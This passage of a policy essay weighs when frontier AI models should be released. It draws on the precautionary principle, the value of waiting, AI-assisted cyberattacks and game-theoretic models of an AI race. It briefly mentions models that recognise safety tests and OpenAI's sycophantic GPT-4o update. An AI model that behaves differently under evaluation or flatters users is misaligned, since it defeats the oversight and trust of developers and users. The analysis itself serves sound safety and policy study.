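Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, argues that the rule makes sense if people use it only under conditions he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, following a later paper of Gardiner's, there are four:

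1. The decision-makers do not know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

A frontier model can plausibly meet the condition about unknown probabilities, since developers cannot reliably predict how it will behave in new situations. A chatbot's everyday mistakes do not meet it, because developers can count them.

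It is harder to show that the potential gains matter little. Gardiner argues this about climate change by citing estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a loss of this size would delay the income Americans would otherwise reach in 2060 until 2062. Delaying a model might be similar, since most people would get the same benefits a little later. But patients who die while waiting for a treatment would never get them. So it is easier to show that the gains matter little for a slightly better chatbot than for a model that can meet an urgent need.

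When critics of AI describe an unacceptable outcome, they often mean human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not establish the whole path. An AI agent that breaks into a company shows that a model can cause harm outside its test, but not that the harm would spread across the world, that people would fail to stop it, or that the survivors could never recover. Claims about extinction therefore need care, but an outcome can be unacceptable without being permanent, as an attack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would be.

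How much evidence of danger people should require depends on what is at stake. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and concluding it is empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but if someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse. The evidence has not changed, but he now needs to be more certain. Similarly, a safety test that is good enough for a model that writes captions may not be good enough for one that can find flaws in every major operating system.

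The burden of proof also affects what companies find out. If people treat a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to investigate. Requiring the maker to show that the product is safe would give it a reason to investigate, which would help with the kind of convenient ignorance that Margaret Mitchell suspected at Google. The standard of proof can still be lower than certainty, which no developer could reach.

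### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it prohibits anything that might cause harm, and doing nothing might also cause harm. Taken seriously, he writes, it would be paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

The objection applies to AI. If a company releases a model, someone might use it to attack a hospital, but if the company withholds it, the hospital might fail to find the flaw that lets an attacker in. A principle that prohibits every option with any chance of a terrible outcome would prohibit both.

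Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains. They also worry more about dangers they can easily imagine. Someone who has read about AI agents breaking into companies can picture another break-in more easily than a patient dying because a model that would have saved them was delayed. People may focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and to neglect the side effects of regulation.

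Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few of them hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends, and that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Steel also found that in cases critics had called excessive precaution, the authorities often had not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin.

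This reply answers the claim that every form of precaution is paralysing, but Sunstein's point still limits what precaution can justify. Gardiner's rule supports withholding a model only if the worst result of withholding it is acceptable. If releasing and withholding the model could both end in disaster, the rule cannot settle the choice. The disagreement then depends on facts, such as whether hospitals need this model to defend themselves and whether the company could give it to them without releasing it to everyone. Limited access for defenders does fairly well by Steel's standard, because it reduces one danger without greatly increasing the other.

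People can also be cautious for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism that applies when people cannot assign precise probabilities from a general tendency to give bad outcomes extra weight. The distinction affects how long precaution should last. Someone who is cautious only because the probability of disaster is unknown could accept a release once good tests had shown that probability to be one in a million, but someone who gives disasters extra weight might still refuse.

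Other critics doubt that any single rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. Toxicologists have a similar practice. To set a limit for people, they usually divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, without claiming that people are 100 times more sensitive. An AI company could similarly treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold whenever its tests cannot rule that out. The practice would matter now, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's thresholds.

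### The value of waiting

People who leave a rainforest standing can still clear it later, but if they clear it, they lose every other use they might have found for it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this difference gives the reversible choice extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this value exists when the decision-maker is uncertain about the outcomes, may learn more later, and has at least one option that could be irreversible. The argument does not depend on a special fear of risk, so people who reject the precautionary principle can still accept it.

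An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 100 if a company released it now, but has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a loss of 10,000. The expected value of releasing it now is:

100 − (0.02 × 10,000) = −100

Alternatively, the company can spend time testing the model. The delay reduces the benefit to 70, and the test catches 80% of bad systems without ever rejecting a good one. If the test finds a flaw, the company does not release the model and gets nothing. This happens 1.6% of the time. The company releases the model the other 98.4% of the time, including a 0.4% chance that it has a flaw the test missed. The expected value is:

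(0.984 × 70) − (0.004 × 10,000) ≈ 29

Without the test, the company's best choice would be never to release the model. That choice has a value of 0, so the chance to learn is worth about 29. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before a different choice became best.

| Input | Value in the example | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
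| Chance of a flaw | 2% | Below 0.38% | 0.38% to 3.4% | Above 3.4% |
| Loss from a flaw | 10,000 | Below 1,945 | 1,945 to 17,220 | Above 17,220 |
| Share of flaws the test catches | 80% | Never best | Above 65% | Below 65% |
| Benefit now | 100 | Above 229 | Below 229 | Never best |
| Benefit after waiting | 70 | Never best | Above 41 | Below 41 |

Reasonable people disagree about release partly because they estimate the chance of a flaw differently. In the table, someone who puts that chance at 0.1% should release the model now, while someone who puts it at 5% should never release it, even after the test. Nobody can reliably tell which estimate is right for a real frontier model.

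Waiting also has no value unless the company learns something. If the test caught nothing, waiting would have an expected value of 70 − 200 = −130, which is worse than releasing the model immediately. This makes models that recognise tests a serious problem, because a company that delays a release for six months to repeat those tests gives up benefits without gaining safety. If the test catches fewer than 65% of flaws, the company should either find a better test or withhold the model. False alarms matter less in this example, since testing would still be worthwhile if it wrongly rejected four in ten safe models.

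The size of the loss depends partly on how the company releases the model. If the company hosts the model and could shut it down in time to prevent 90% of the damage, the loss falls to 1,000, and releasing now has an expected value of 80, compared with about 65 for testing first. With open weights, the company cannot limit the loss this way, so testing first is still better. The 90% figure also assumes that someone notices the problem quickly and that the damage builds up gradually, but shutting down a model does little good if it has already helped someone release a pathogen.

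Irreversible harm can also count against waiting. Greenhouse gases that countries emit while they debate climate policy stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. A death that a model could have prevented is irreversible too. The fall in benefit from 100 to 70 in the example represents such losses, and a larger fall would favour an earlier release. The example also assumes that no rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

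### Attacks using released models

Released models have already caused some harm, but in September 2026 there was little sign of it in the number of cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, expected such a rise and warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

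On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks". Security professionals originally built these programs, which direct AI models through the steps of an attack, to test their own defences. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks mainly to the wide availability of these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

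The most prominent framework was Artex. Attackers had reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run on a large scale. Their activity is also conspicuous and easy for defenders to detect, although future versions may be stealthier.

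The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and it thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that removes old access keys and protects its internet connections is much harder for a person or a program to attack. This is evidence that released models have not yet made computer systems impossible to defend.

But organisations have neglected this advice for years, and many came to no harm because attackers had limited time. The agency says that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The victims are often patients or customers who had no say in how the organisation secured their data. The harm can be prevented, but the organisation is often better placed to do so than the victims or the AI developer.

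These attacks are also weak evidence about the dangers of opacity. The models were mostly doing what their users wanted, and a developer could understand a model perfectly and still let attackers use it. Better understanding might help a developer remove dangerous abilities, but this sort of harm depends more on who has access to a model than on whether it behaves unexpectedly.

It is hard to tell how much harm a model's release has caused. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. Researchers can see that about five extra people have fallen ill but cannot tell which of the 15 patients would have been healthy without the chemical. A rise in AI-assisted attacks is similar, because some of the attackers would have struck anyway with other tools. A victim who cannot show that a particular model made the difference will struggle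 to get compensation, which weakens one of the usual justifications for imposing a risk.

The evidence may soon be out of date. The attackers in November relied largely on cheap models, which were probably well behind the best. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

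### What the arguments rule out

The consent argument rules out releases that leave bystanders with a serious risk and nothing in return, but not a service that operates under public rules, expands gradually and compensates victims. It counts more heavily against open weights, because no public body can reverse its approval once people have downloaded them. But it would allow a company to publish a small translation model that could do little harm.

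Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies only to models that could realistically cause an unacceptable disaster. It rules out releasing the weights of such a model unless developers can show that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, even by retraining it. It also rules out offering the model as a hosted service if the disaster could happen before anyone shut the service down. Neither conclusion holds if withholding the model would leave people exposed to an equally bad disaster. A stricter, rights-based version requires people to avoid any plausible threat to others' basic rights, however improbable, if they can do so without giving up their own. This version would stop the release of nearly every frontier model, and it would be hard to apply if withholding a model also put lives at risk.

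The argument from the value of waiting rules out fewer releases. It holds that a company should delay an irreversible step only while what it can still learn is worth more than the benefits it loses by waiting. For example, the company could offer a hosted version first and decide a year later whether to release the weights. It could release the hosted version immediately if the likely harm was small or easy to stop.

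All three arguments also apply to internal deployment, so a developer that withholds a model because it might cause a disaster has to explain why its own staff can safely use it.

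## The argument that someone else would release it anyway

Testing a model for longer before release improves safety only if no rival releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. Many people in government and industry expect that a rival would. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

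Altman made the commercial version of this argument in 2025, when he said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. Anthropic gives a related reason for building frontier models. In its published constitution for its Claude models, the company says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its own work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

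The argument is much older than AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, another country would supply the arms.

1. If a careful company holds back a model, a rival will soon release a similar one.
2. The rival will take less care than the company would have taken.
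3. So holding back prevents little harm and may even add to it.
4. A careful company at the front can improve the outcome, for example by setting standards that others follow.
5. It is not wrong to do something harmful if the same harm, or worse, would have happened anyway.
6. So a careful company may release its model, and perhaps should.

Bessent was talking about whether to keep developing AI, and Anthropic was talking about whether to work at the frontier. Neither claim is quite a reason to release a particular model on a particular day, since a company can build a model and keep it internal or release it a month later.

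### How soon a rival would catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best proprietary ones. He used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

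Other measures put the gap at four to ten months. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers cannot train on questions they haven't seen.

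Other proprietary developers can catch up even faster. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's API in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models he listed from OpenAI and Google each scored 53. With four companies this close, any of them can reasonably expect a rival to release something similar within months.

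But these gaps show how quickly rivals match released models, and rivals might take longer to match a withheld one. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a rival could be further behind a company's best internal model than behind its best public one. Rivals can also train on a released model's outputs. If some of their speed comes from copying, a company that withholds its model also delays its rivals. Nobody has measured how long that delay would be, but how soon someone else has a similar model depends partly on what the leading company does.

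### What three months is worth

Even a short delay can prevent a lot of harm if the harm happens steadily. Suppose a new model would let attackers break into 40 more organisations a month. If its developer withholds it and a rival releases an equivalent three months later, the delay prevents about 120 break-ins.

A delay helps less against a single disaster that would happen whenever such a model came out, because it only postpones the disaster unless somebody uses the time to prepare. The defenders in the earlier example, who repair 100 flaws a week, could repair about 1,300 in 93 days and about 2,800 in the longer gap that Barry found in cybersecurity. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the company gives defenders early access and on how fast they work.

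The gap also gives the leading company time for its own tests. A developer three months ahead of its closest rival can spend two months on testing and still release first, but a developer two weeks ahead cannot. The argument is therefore more persuasive among the leading proprietary developers, where the gaps are smaller, than between those developers and the makers of open-weight models.

### Whether the rival is less careful

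Every company can say that its rivals are less careful, but they cannot all be right. Some insiders doubt that any of the leading companies is careful enough. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. Axios quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

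Bessent's claim about China has some support. Moonshot published the weights of a model close to the frontier and can never take them back, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers. But Amazon also publishes weights, so this is not only a Chinese practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

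Bessent himself later said, in November, that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This does not show that China would pause if the United States did, but the United States has not tried any restraint that would test the prediction that "the Chinese won't pause."

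### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The argument also relies on the moral premise that a person may do something harmful if it would have happened anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down.

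Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything. Someone will always work as a hired killer or a torturer, so by the same reasoning it would make no difference who accepted those jobs. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in such cases. But Glover thinks it is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, because the consequences seem to be the same whoever does the job.

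People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover doubts that this helps. He cites David Lyons, who argued that a fair version of the question has to include all the relevant facts, such as that another qualified scientist would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs *when someone else would otherwise do so*, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can be dangerous. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country did may be the only one to disarm, and its enemies may destroy it.

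Glover thinks an argument from side effects is more promising. If the scientist refuses, he can do something more useful, and he may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts, he can no longer criticise such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to hold the research back by working slowly, he has to deceive his employers all the time, and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. Glover admits that side effects do not always favour refusal, since an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a great deal to lose.

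Glover says it could matter a lot if somebody as prominent as Bertrand Russell refused to go along with a common wrong. Any frontier AI developer is in a position more like Russell's than an unknown scientist's, because there are only a few such developers and governments, customers and rivals all watch what they do. Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's choice influences others, whose choices then influence more people. When people abandon a currency, for instance, others lose confidence in it and abandon it too. A safety standard could collapse in the same way, because each company that drops it makes it easier for the next to do so.

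Derek Parfit attacked the moral premise more directly. The New Statesman (2025) retells his story of the Harmless Torturers, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, two companies that each release a dangerous model cannot both escape blame by saying the other would have done it anyway.

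Kagan (2011) tries to answer the problem while keeping the focus on consequences. He argues that when many people together cause harm, each person's act usually has some chance of being the one that makes the difference, and a small chance of a large effect can be a strong reason not to act. A company that is fairly sure its restraint will not influence its rivals should still consider the chance that it will.

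Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), objected to judging such choices by consequences alone. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly, so his refusal would probably make the world slightly worse. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. This argument is more convincing for a person's deepest commitments than for a company's decision to release a model. If people outside the company would be safer with a careful company's model on the market than without it, they have little reason to care about the company's integrity.

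### The choice to wait when a rival will not

In the earlier release-or-wait example, with its 2% chance of a loss of 10,000, testing first was worth about 29 and immediate release −100.

Now suppose a rival is about to release an equally useful and risky system without testing it. Since the public will already have the rival's system, the company's model adds half as much benefit as before. Its benefit falls from 100 to 50 if the company releases it now, and from 70 to 35 if the company tests it first.

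The result depends on whether the two systems have the same flaw. They might if the danger is an ability that any model this strong would have, such as finding weaknesses in software. If the disaster happens only once however many companies release, the expected value to the public when both release immediately is:

150 − (0.02 × 10,000) = −50

If the company tests first and the rival does not, the public bears the same risk and gets less benefit:

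100 + (0.984 × 35) − (0.02 × 10,000) ≈ −66

Alternatively, each system may have its own flaws, so that a second release would bring a separate 2% chance of disaster. The table shows the expected value to the public in both cases.

| What the companies do | Both systems have the same flaw | Each system has its own flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | −50 | −250 |
| Rival releases now, company tests first | −66 | −106 |
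| Rival releases now, company never releases | −100 | −100 |
| Both test first | 63 | 24 |

If the rival's system has the same flaw, a company that waits alone gains nothing for the public and deprives it of some benefit. Testing is then worthwhile only if the rival tests too.

If the flaws are separate, the careless rival strengthens the case for restraint. The public already gets most of the benefit from the rival's system, so a second risky system is not worth its risk, even after testing. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had this kind of flaw. The update harmed OpenAI's own users, and nobody else would have released it if OpenAI had held it back. People who say that someone else would release it anyway assume that the rival's system would do the same harm *instead of* theirs. This is plausible for cyberattacks by people who can choose among several models, but much less so for faults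 that come from one company's training.

Even with the same flaw in both systems, a small chance of influencing the rival can change the answer. If the company's decision to test first has a probability q of persuading the rival to do so as well, testing first is better for the public when:

63q − 66(1 − q) > −50

This is true when q is above about 12%. The company can increase its influence by sharing its test results, since even a careless rival may not want to release a system with a flaw it already knows about.

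### How the prediction can make itself true

In the example with a shared flaw, a company does best for the public by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is releasing immediately or testing first. Two careful companies that each mistake the other for a careless one will therefore both release immediately, and each will think the other's release proved it right. Although both companies wanted what was best for the public, the public ends up with −50 when it could have had 63.

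In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about AI as a race. The talk alone can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries harder, so it may help start a race. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

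By 2026 talk of an AI race was common in American politics. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level ability. In China, the Huxiu commentary on Pachocki's essay used American talk of an arms race as a reason for China to keep up its own pace. Statements like these give each country evidence that the other will not stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the same feedback loop, in which each country or company that speeds up pressures the others to speed up too.

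Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had already questioned whether racing benefits even the winner. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argued that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and give safety research less chance to work. They also doubted that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, rival governments that understood their own interests would prefer an agreement to a race. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead assumes that coming second would be a disaster, and a country that believes this will take almost any risk to avoid it.

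In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long period in which countries cannot tell how powerful their rivals' AI is. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on countries being open about their progress, which is hard to expect from competitors who each believe that losing would be a disaster.

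Talk alone can create only so much of a race. Moonshot may have its own commercial reasons for publishing strong models, and it might continue even if every American official stopped talking about winning. The prediction that someone else will release a model is most likely to be self-fulfilling among a few companies that watch one another closely, and less likely to be where a competitor would act the same way whatever the others did.

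### Whether restraint leaves the lead to the careless

People who accept all this can still reply that the developers who worry most about safety are the most likely to hold back, so the ones who keep going will on average care less about it. If every researcher at the leading companies who shared Coxon's fears resigned as he did, the people still building the models would be those who worried least. A company that stops releasing models also loses the revenue that pays for its research, and its customers move to rivals that may spend less on safety.

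A lead may also bring bargaining power. In May 2026 Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, China might be less willing to negotiate with a United States that had fallen behind.

This is a strong argument against a careful company giving up AI development altogether, but a weaker reason to release a particular model quickly. A company three months ahead can spend several weeks on tests without losing its lead, and it can hold back a dangerous model while it keeps selling an older one. It also does not have to publish weights to stay at the frontier, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown.

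The argument also assumes that the careful leader will eventually use its lead to reduce the danger. It could test for longer than its rivals, or offer to slow down if they do too. But a government or company that thinks it must never fall behind will always have a reason to put this off. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a company releases each model as soon as its least careful rival would, its good intentions do not make the public any safer. A company that relies on this argument should be able to name a risk it would refuse to take even if a rival took it first.

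## How a race can weaken guardrails: the formal models

A company that leads a race has to decide how careful it can be without losing its lead. That depends on how close its rivals are, how it expects them to react, and how much it would mind losing. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out what companies would do under exact assumptions about these factors. The models can show under what conditions the incentives in a race lead to weaker guardrails, but not how real AI companies behave.

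Most of the models are solved by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own choice. Companies can get stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike. Suppose two companies each test their AI systems for one month, and either would lose customers if it alone tested for two. Neither will test for longer, even if each would prefer that both test for two months.

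### A rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

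A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a successful AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, which know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The rival compares two payoffs:

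- If it undercuts the leader and wins, it gets about s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e).

Undercutting is better for the rival when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety level just low enough to remove the temptation:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a safety level of about 0.4, which is worth more to the rival than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the teams are more hostile, with an enmity of 1, the leader still wins but lowers its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

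A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams can choose complete safety, so a race does not weaken safety if one team is far enough ahead or if the teams care little who wins. However, the units are abstract, so nobody can say whether a company three months ahead of its closest rival has a lead of 0.2 or 2.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a fixed maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. When the maximum is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. The figures in the table are calculated from their formulas, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

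| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and more information about where each team stands often does too. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, and it takes on extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. But a leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

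Both patterns have exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little.

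In this much simplified model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do later. There is only one prize, and a team never gains customers by being safer. An experiment with people still gives some support for the pressure on followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

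### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The newer model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces fixed capabilities with a limited budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first but has less left to lower the risk of catastrophe.

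They found that if the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A simplified example shows part of the reason. Suppose an industry spends 50 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. A firm with no rivals is certain to win, so spending another unit does not improve its chances. If two firms spend 25 units each, one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. If five firms spend 10 units each, one more unit raises a firm's chance by about 1.6 points, because the firm starts with a 20% chance rather than 50% and so has more to gain.

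A firm also has less reason to protect its safety budget when it has more rivals, because its precautions matter only if it wins the race. With five equal firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms put so much into speed that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet they keep racing. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

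Suppose that AGI would be worth 100 to the winner if it were safe, would cost every firm 100 if it were catastrophic, and has a 60% chance of being catastrophic. Building it then has an expected value of −20 for the winner:

(0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 100) = −20

One of five equal firms would have an expected payoff of −52 if it raced, because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning the prize:

(0.4 × 0.2 × 100) − (0.6 × 100) = −52

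But if one firm dropped out and the others carried on with the same risk, it would get −60. So it races, even though all five firms would be better off if none did. This assumes that dropping out would not make the others slower or more careful. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model a firm can sometimes slow its competitors by convincingly committing to a slower, safer course.

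The model also gives a reason to be careful about limiting firms' access to computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

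Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who compete in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. He found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make the players less reckless. The level of activity they can settle on depends only on the most reckless player. So whether five companies are more dangerous than two depends on how the danger arises, and nobody knows which model is closer to AI.

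### When danger makes firms hold back

Real companies can watch one another and change course. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies pace the frontier, meaning slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

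In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, the level of capability that society can currently handle, rises at a steady speed, g, whatever the firms do. As long as both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all their profits.

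A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of α per year and lowers its rival's at a rate of β per year, where α is larger than β. If both firms develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β per year.

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If they both pace, they rise with the threshold and their profits grow at g(α − β), with no danger. If they both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard rate of λ. (In the simplest version of the model, the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as a firm passes the threshold.) With a discount rate of r, a firm values the two futures, as multiples of its current yearly profit, at:

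pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get by racing, and λ is the hazard they accept in return. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed (g = 0.5) and joint racing raises profits by 10% a year (α − β = 0.1), both firms prefer pacing once λ reaches 5% a year.

Even so, the firms may not pace. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2, the hazard is 10% a year and r is 12%. Pacing is then worth about 14 years of current profit to each firm, and racing only about 8. But if the firms are level and one is sure its rival will race whatever happens, slowing down would give up profit without reducing the danger, because the rival would go above the threshold anyway.

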